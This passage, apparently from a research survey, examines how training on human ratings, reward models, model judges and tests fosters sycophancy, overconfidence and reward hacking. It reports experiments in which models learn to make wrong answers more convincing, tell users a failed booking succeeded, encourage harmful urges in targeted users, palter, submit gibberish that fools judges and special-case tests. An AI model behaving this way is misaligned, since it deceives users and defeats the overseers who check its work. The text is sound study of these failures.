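The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people clearly favored responses that endorsed mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. This could explain the result, since visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

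### From a slight preference to a constant bonus

Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula given earlier for the probability that a person prefers one response to another. Solving it for the difference between the two scores gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where P is the probability that people prefer A to B.

Suppose two responses have the same content, but one hedges and the other doesn't, and raters choose the unhedged one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the unhedged response higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If raters have the same preference whether or not the content is correct, wrong responses will also score 0.20 higher when they don't hedge.

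Suppose also that raters choose a right answer over a wrong one 60% of the time, which makes correctness worth 0.41. If the two effects add up, a hedged right answer beats an unhedged wrong one by 0.21, so training still favors right answers. But the policy can always leave out the hedge, even when it can't find the right answer.

Training can turn this small bonus into a near-universal habit. As Shapira and colleagues explain, when designers maximize reward but penalize drift from the starting model, the ideal result is a policy that produces each response y with probability

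$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward. If the starting model hedges half the time and nothing else differs, the trained policy gives plain responses 55% of the time when β is 1, which matches the raters' preference. That share rises to 88% when β is 10 and 99% when β is 25, so strong training nearly eliminates hedging even though the raters only slightly preferred plain responses.

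GRPO can have a similar effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four of eight equally good responses hedge, the plain ones get an advantage of +1 and the hedged ones −1, whether the bonus for not hedging is 0.20 or 20. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division, so a bonus of 0.20 would give advantages of only +0.10 and −0.10. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant and argues that a reward model's errors matter most when they change an advantage's sign.

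Reward models may exaggerate raters' preferences. Zhou and colleagues gave the public reward model questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings would mean that people prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the preference in the data is only slight. Raters don't normally see openings without answers, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the model clearly scored doubtful openings lower.

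*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a related bias by adding confidence scores to the ends of responses. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to a response with a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 than to the same response with a score of 0 to 3, even when people had originally rejected that response. Preference datasets rarely include such scores, so the reward models had probably extended a preference for confident wording to confident numbers.

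Reward models favor agreement only some of the time. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

Whether the reward favors agreement depends partly on how strong the raters' preferences are, so a few cases of flattery that almost everyone dislikes can outweigh many that people mildly enjoy. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and reject it 99% of the time in the tenth. In log-odds, agreement gains 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and loses 4.60 in the tenth, an average of about −0.09 per pair. The reward then slightly favors correction, even though raters chose agreement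 more often than not.

### What trained models learned

The evidence on whether policies pick up these biases is more mixed, and it is clearest for hedging. Zhou and colleagues asked models to answer questions and express how certain they were. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models with it expressed certainty more often. One GPT-3 model that had learned only from demonstrations still expressed more doubt, so the change probably came from preference training.

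Leng and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. Both gave a range of scores before training and mostly high scores after it.

Optimizing for reward affects sycophancy differently depending on the prompt and the kind of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues used a reward model to select the best of n responses to each prompt. They found that increasing n made agreement with the user's mistake more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and less common where it scored correction higher. Across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

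Sharma and colleagues found that as Anthropic's Claude 2 was trained, its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-n selection among responses from an earlier model, Claude 1.3, selecting from more responses made these repeated mistakes less common. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences were not the only cause.

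Personal information in the prompt has a similar effect without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

Calibration is a more general measure of overconfidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare the finished chat versions of six models with the versions that had only learned to predict text.

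| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

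All six became more accurate but less well calibrated, partly because chat models are overconfident in their own answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer as coming from the user, the models' confidence in it fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they measured it.

This comparison covers everything developers did after the first stage of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences. An experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) suggests that overconfidence can arise without human preferences. A small Qwen model stayed well calibrated when trained on demonstrations of correct answers, but became worse calibrated with reinforcement learning or with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. On the classification tasks, each pair consisted of the correct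 label and a randomly chosen wrong one, so raters' preferences could not have affected the result.

Answer keys can also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance. The same incentive applies when an answer checker supplies the reward during training.

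Calibration error can also fall while a model remains overconfident. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training harms calibration, but the error fell in 9 of their 12 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On school arithmetic with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98% before training and nearly 100% after, so the error fell only because the model answered more questions correctly.

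### Rewarding appropriate confidence

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of removing the reward for high stated confidence. In one, they trained the reward model further on copies of responses with different confidence scores, so that it rewarded high confidence in responses people had chosen and low confidence in those they had rejected. On school arithmetic, calibration error was 6.4 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than with the original reward model.

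The other method leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what remains, and then adjusts the score:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 if a response scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 point below. On a test of common sense, the calibration error was 0.05 with this method and 0.17 with ordinary training, at about the same accuracy.

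Neither method needs an answer key, which makes both easier to use but also limits them, because they tie confidence to the reward model's score for the response. If the reward model scores a polished wrong answer highly, the second method gives the policy extra reward for expressing confidence in it.

To limit sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. They did not train a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), where a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. Agreement is hard to detect reliably because a response can endorse a belief by leaving out the facts against it. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

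Ono and colleagues give less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. This method beat the alternatives in most of their tests on summaries and general requests, with a stronger reward model as the reference grader. But it addresses uncertainty in the reward model, and a bias that nearly all raters share may not create any. Groups of reward models have a similar problem. Ono and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that policies still exploit misleading features when every model in the group rewards them.

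Replacing human raters with a model judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. Its rate of unwarranted agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with rubrics that played those values down. They had chosen values likely to raise the rate, and values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

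### What people notice

Human raters also catch errors that other graders miss. For example, the workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues would probably have given low ratings to the refusals that fooled GPT-4.1. They rarely disagreed about what counted as a refusal, and they penalized refusals more than any other error.

Raters who gave overall scores had no list of errors and could use whatever criteria they thought important. A person can object to an answer that is offensive or strange, while a unit test or rubric can penalize only the faults its writer anticipated. In attention checks that paired a response to the prompt with one taken from a different prompt, workers rated the mismatched response lower over 97% of the time. The study could not measure how well they noticed harmful content, because fewer than 1% of the responses contained any.

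People can also make good use of expressions of doubt if they learn how reliable those expressions are. Zhou and colleagues had people play a 50-round game. In each round, players decided whether to trust an AI system's answer and then learned whether they had decided correctly. When the system expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, players decided correctly 97% of the time. When it was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, players decided correctly only 86% of the time in later rounds, even though the system was by then reliable. Raters usually get no such feedback, so they have little chance to learn that a hedged answer may be the better one.

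More time and expertise should also help. In responses with an ordinary tone, the researchers in Hosking's study found factual errors nearly five times as often as the workers did. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues judged their hurried raters against an answer key produced by three to five people with no time limit.

Giving raters a checklist of errors is a cheaper way to help them. Hosking and colleagues found that when workers looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected nearly all of those errors more closely. But the same workers had missed most of the factual errors, and even with a checklist, raters can't account for errors they haven't found.

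## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch

Raters miss errors in confident or agreeable answers whether or not their ratings are used to train a model. This bias alone does not show that training on their ratings makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. If it does, developers who rely on human checks get less protection from them as training continues.

To test whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch, researchers have to compare how often raters accept wrong answers as correct (their false positive rate) before and after the model is trained. Both sets of wrong answers should be to the same questions, because a model that had improved would still be wrong only on the hardest ones, which people find difficult to judge anyway.

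### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues ran this experiment on two tasks. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

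For the reading task, they trained two policies, each against a different reward model. One reward model was specific to the task and trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. The other was general and trained on 38,716 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

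Thirty-five people from the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated answers to the reading task. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round. Raters had three minutes per reading question and ten per programming question. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the answers came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

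| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain why they rose. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

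Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters could not have produced this result. The raters had not become careless either, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own arguments, for example by arguing for one answer and ending up defending the other, or by inventing irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently for one answer, and the evidence it invented was more relevant. When it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In other arguments, it selected real passages that seemed to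 support the wrong answer, or made a subtle error about cause and effect.

After training, the model's programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on running tests. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the rater and the starting model's did not, although the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the problem's full test suite and the starting model's passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote less of the code that raters check first, such as lines that might read past the end of a list.

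Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code on cue, but it did little better than chance on the models trained for approval. Those models may have learned persuasive habits without representing them as deceptive, although a probe can fail for many reasons.

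As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, and the false positive rate rose much less. In the reading task, however, the reward did not depend on the arguments, and raters often found them so unconvincing that they marked themselves unsure, which counted as not accepting the answer.

In the programming task, the control rewarded programs that passed all the tests, not just the two simplest. The task therefore compared strong tests with weak ones and used no human ratings in the reward, so its results are also evidence about the weak unit tests discussed earlier. If a model learns to pass simple tests, people who check programs with simple tests will tend to accept its work, even if it has learned nothing about people.

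### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and repeated part of the study. They found two serious problems with the reading task.

The reward models scored each argument without seeing the story. They had only the question and the two possible answers, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. It could rarely work out which answer was right, so it could earn more reward only by arguing better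 for whichever answer it gave.

They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 cannot take in such long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

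In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to explain why the original policy learned so little. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or its instructions, though they did not find out which.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits on the reward model were deliberate. It judged answers without the article to simulate real raters, who have no time to check a long article for every answer. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They still describe the behavior as unintended because they neither instructed the models to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded deception, but they accept that intention is a matter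 of degree.

The critics object that the paper never explained these choices. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader could not have learned from it what each model saw. Another weakness in the defense is that the simulated rater was worse informed than the real ones. The human raters had the story in front of them for three minutes and could at least look for a quotation, which the reward model could not do.

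Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming runs. Their computing power was limited, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days. In the programming code, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and that the policy could write at most 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they doubted that these faults explained most of the programming result.

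They also measured only how often the policy was right in their new run. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become better at making its wrong answers convincing. Suppose the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original. Raters would have missed a larger share of the wrong answers, but because the policy's error rate fell from 51% to 28%, they would have accepted a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions after training (0.28 × 0.702), down from about 24% before (0.51 × 0.467).

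The re-examination thus undermines the reading task as evidence about ordinary training, in which the reward model can normally see the whole prompt. The task still supports a narrower finding, that training can make wrong answers more convincing to hurried people when neither the policy nor its reward model has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether explanations alone mislead people

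Any explanation might make an answer more believable, even if the model was not trained for approval. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material alongside the answers. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the study's reported accuracy and recall.

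| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures seem to support a weaker claim. The full reasoning and the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 2-to-5-point increase could easily be due to chance, as could the apparent benefit of showing both sides.

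The increases in the reading task were much larger, at more than 20 points. The people, tasks and models all differed, but the contrast suggests that training for approval can hide errors more than explanations alone do.

### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. They say this has already happened in released products, though the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators.

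One difference between annotators and users is how much the policy can learn about them. An annotator usually rates answers to somebody else's prompt, so the policy has no information about the annotator. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll also took part in the re-examination.) A user's messages may reveal a great deal about the person who will rate the answer, and so may the prompts of annotators who write their own.

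Williams and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

In another task, which resembled therapy, users described urges to do things such as take drugs, and most users rewarded sensible advice. When only 2% rewarded encouragement instead, the policy learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their urges, while still behaving properly with everybody else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. A developer who checked average behavior would probably have missed the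 problem.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

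The therapy model's written reasoning mostly justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often described manipulating the user for that purpose. Training had not included written reasoning, and such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The larger limitation is that every user was simulated. The experiment shows what a policy can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but it does not measure how many real users do.

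On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test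 for sycophancy and released the update.

This is good evidence that user approval can make a released model worse and then fail to reveal the problem. It is weaker evidence that errors became harder to catch, because the change was obvious within days of everyone getting access. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

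### When users cannot see the facts

Shoppers who ask an assistant about a product often can't check the reply before rating it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used a simulated shop to study what a model learns in this situation. The user could see only prices, while the assistant had a table of product features. The researchers varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, showed that it lacked that feature, or gave no information about it. They compared a Llama 3 model before and after training for user satisfaction.

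| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each situation came up equally often, so about 73% of the assistant's claims that the product had the feature matched the table before training. After training, only 39% did, not much more than the 33% we would expect if the claims had nothing to do with the table. Even so, users were happier after training, and more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction score.

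The model does not seem to have become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and took the probability it gave to each option as a measure of its belief. To measure how far its claims departed from its beliefs, they used an index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it says so. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 with training, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it believed.

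The study also examined paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering became more common and more harmful after training. A response that contained it lowered the value of the user's eventual choice by 0.49 on the study's scale before training and by 0.89 afterwards. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. Paltering is hard to catch because someone who checks each statement will find nothing false.

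This result depends on a model judge's ability to recognize paltering, which is hard to verify because people barely agreed with one another when labeling such language. Misleading language of various kinds also increased much less outside the shop, by 8% to 10% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop.

In the reading, booking and shopping experiments, the raters lacked the facts they needed to check the answers (the story, the failed booking and the list of features, respectively). Their ratings therefore could not favor a true answer over an equally appealing false one. Most of the evidence that training for approval makes errors more convincing comes from situations like these. It is much less clear what happens when raters have the relevant facts and enough time to use them.

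One remedy is to ask for ratings only after the outcome is known. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the shop study, tested this by simulating what happened after the conversation before collecting the rating. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of users' choices fell sharply. With delayed ratings, that value rose throughout training, and the assistant learned to tell users when a product lacked the feature they wanted.

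## The same work graded by tests, models and people: who catches what

Graders are hard to compare because the task usually changes with the grader. Tests grade programs, model judges grade medical advice, and people rate arguments about long stories. If the resulting policies make different errors, some of the difference may come from the tasks.

The cleanest experiment would train three copies of a policy on the same task, rewarding one with tests, one with a model judge and one with human ratings. No published study seems to have done this. Gupta and Joshi excluded most studies of human-judged reward from their survey, so the 58 they covered were unlikely to include one. Wen and colleagues compared human-judged reward with a reward for correct answers on their reading task. Other studies have trained one policy with two graders, or had several graders assess the same finished work.

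### Answer checkers and model judges

A rule-based checker and a model judge can both grade mathematics against an answer key. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of both on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the study's error rates as reported by Gupta and Joshi. Youden's index, J, is 1 minus the sum of the two rates.

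| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and 400 are right. The checker accepts 358 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 335 right answers and 202 wrong ones, so nearly 38% of the answers it rewards are wrong. If the policy improves until 800 answers are right and the judge's error rates stay the same, that share falls to 9%. J is positive for both graders, so training with either one should improve the policy as long as the policy doesn't learn to trigger the grader's errors.

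The judge did worse in both directions because competition problems mostly have short answers, which suit a rule-based checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also tested checkers on questions from fields such as physics and finance, where one popular checker accepted only 47% of right answers. J equals the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, so the checker's J there was at most 0.47, which is lower than the judge's J on MATH-500. The questions differ, so this doesn't show that the judge would have done better on them, but the checker's advantage clearly depends on the kind of answer.

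### One policy trained with different graders

*From Accuracy to Robustness* also used these graders to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One run used only a rule-based checker. The others used a hybrid, in which a model judge re-graded only the answers the checker rejected. The judge could accept a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the key has π/4, but could not reject one the checker had accepted.

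The researchers tried several judges, including a small DeepSeek model before and after fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of good judging. They tested both versions on answers that the checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. A third judge, which other researchers had trained, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86.

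The table gives the best result from each run. The mathematics columns are averages over six benchmarks after training on two sets of problems, and the science column is accuracy on graduate-level questions.

| Source of reward | Mathematics, first set | Mathematics, second set | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Checker alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
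| Checker and untuned judge | 57.3% | – | – |
| Checker and fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Checker and third judge | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

Adding a judge to accept right answers that the checker had rejected improved the policy by about 2 points in mathematics and 3.6 in science, where the checker made far more of these errors. Training with both the checker and an untuned judge took 25.7% longer than training with the checker alone, and the gap in accuracy remained when training continued.

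The fine-tuned judge had looked better than the untuned one, but it produced a worse policy. The researchers used GPT-4o as a reference grader, after confirming that it agreed closely with two people on 1,000 answers. For about 450 steps on the first set of problems, the training reward tracked GPT-4o's scores. Then the reward surged while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply, because the policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish. The 55.6% in the table comes from before accuracy collapsed, so it understates the damage. In science, the reward and GPT-4o's scores diverged after only about 200 steps. With the checker alone, the two stayed close throughout training on the first set.

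It is less clear why the policy exploited only one of the judges. When the researchers submitted empty symbols as answers, the fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of them and the untuned judge 23.6%, which is not a large difference. They suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untuned judge. The untuned judge's prompt may also have protected it, because it showed only the two answers to compare, while the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question made some judges much less likely to accept near-empty responses.

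A judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first did best in these tests. It accepted about 1% or less of each kind of trick that the paper highlights, and when it was used with the checker in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. But on general requests with no answer key, Liu and colleagues saw policies exploit every non-reasoning judge they tried. Reasoning seems to help when a judge has to work out what a good answer would be, while a judge with a key only has to compare two answers, and reasoning may create more opportunities for a trick to mislead it.

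### Finding programs that cheat

A model judge can also read a program that has passed its tests and look for signs of special-casing. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared this method with held-out tests and human review. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with visible tests that the agents could read, run and edit. For each problem, they held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. The judges read the problem and the finished program but saw no tests. People then reviewed the programs that any automatic method had flagged.

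Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, mostly special-casing. Three used heuristics that worked for some inputs and guessed the rest. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. A failed held-out test was therefore a reason to look at the program, but it did not prove that the agent had cheated.

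Held-out tests also missed some programs that did not solve the problem. Three heuristic programs by Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and held-out tests. One of Claude Code's heuristic programs tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones. A comment in the code gave the reason: "Most test cases with large n likely have answer 0". Such a program can pass a held-out test as easily as a visible one if 0 is usually the right output. The held-out tests were a random sample of the original suite, so they had the same gaps.

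On the 145 problems with sound tests, the best judges were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made no mistakes, and GPT-5, which wrongly flagged one program. But every judge missed two or three cases on the nine problems with faulty tests. Some of these tests contradicted the problem. If a program deliberately matched a wrong test, it looked like an honest mistake to a judge that could not see the test. A person who could see both the program and the test could recognize the match.

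These results come from only 12 confirmed reward hacks. People mostly reviewed flagged programs and spot-checked a few others, so a hack that every method missed would probably not have counted against any of them. Judging may also be harder on longer programs. Gabor and colleagues note that the judges in *ImpossibleBench* did much worse on repairs to real software than on LiveCodeBench problems.

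These judges were also used only for detection, so no policy earned reward by getting past them. If their verdicts became part of the reward, a policy could earn more by leaving out comments like the one about 0, even if the code stayed the same.

### Code that works but that maintainers would reject

Software developers want a change to their code to pass the tests, but they also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and include its own tests and documentation. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with human review of the same code.

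In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, and considered none of them ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One of the four did not correctly implement the main function, an error the tests should have caught.

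The agent never saw the tests, so it could not have fitted its code to them. The tests did not measure most of what the reviewers were looking for. Formatting problems, for instance, were about as common in attempts that passed the tests (75%) as in those that failed (73%). The researchers estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take a person 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

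Four passing attempts is a very small sample, and METR's own staff reviewed them. In METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is a project's official version.) Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

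The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

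The maintainers objected to some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Other changes broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. Only the second group are false positives if the tests are meant to identify working code, but both groups are if the tests are meant to identify code that a project can use. Training on test results alone does not reward the policy for improving its code style or documentation. The METR studies evaluated finished models, though, so they do not show that training on tests caused these faults.

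The comparison also has limits. The agents had one attempt with no feedback, while a human developer can normally revise a change after review. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and maintainers may prefer code from later models.

Wen and colleagues found the opposite with students, who had ten minutes per program and approved many that a full test suite rejected. The maintainers knew their projects well and were deciding whether to accept code they would have to look after. So how people compare with tests depends on who is reviewing and how well they know the code.

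### Judges and people on research proposals

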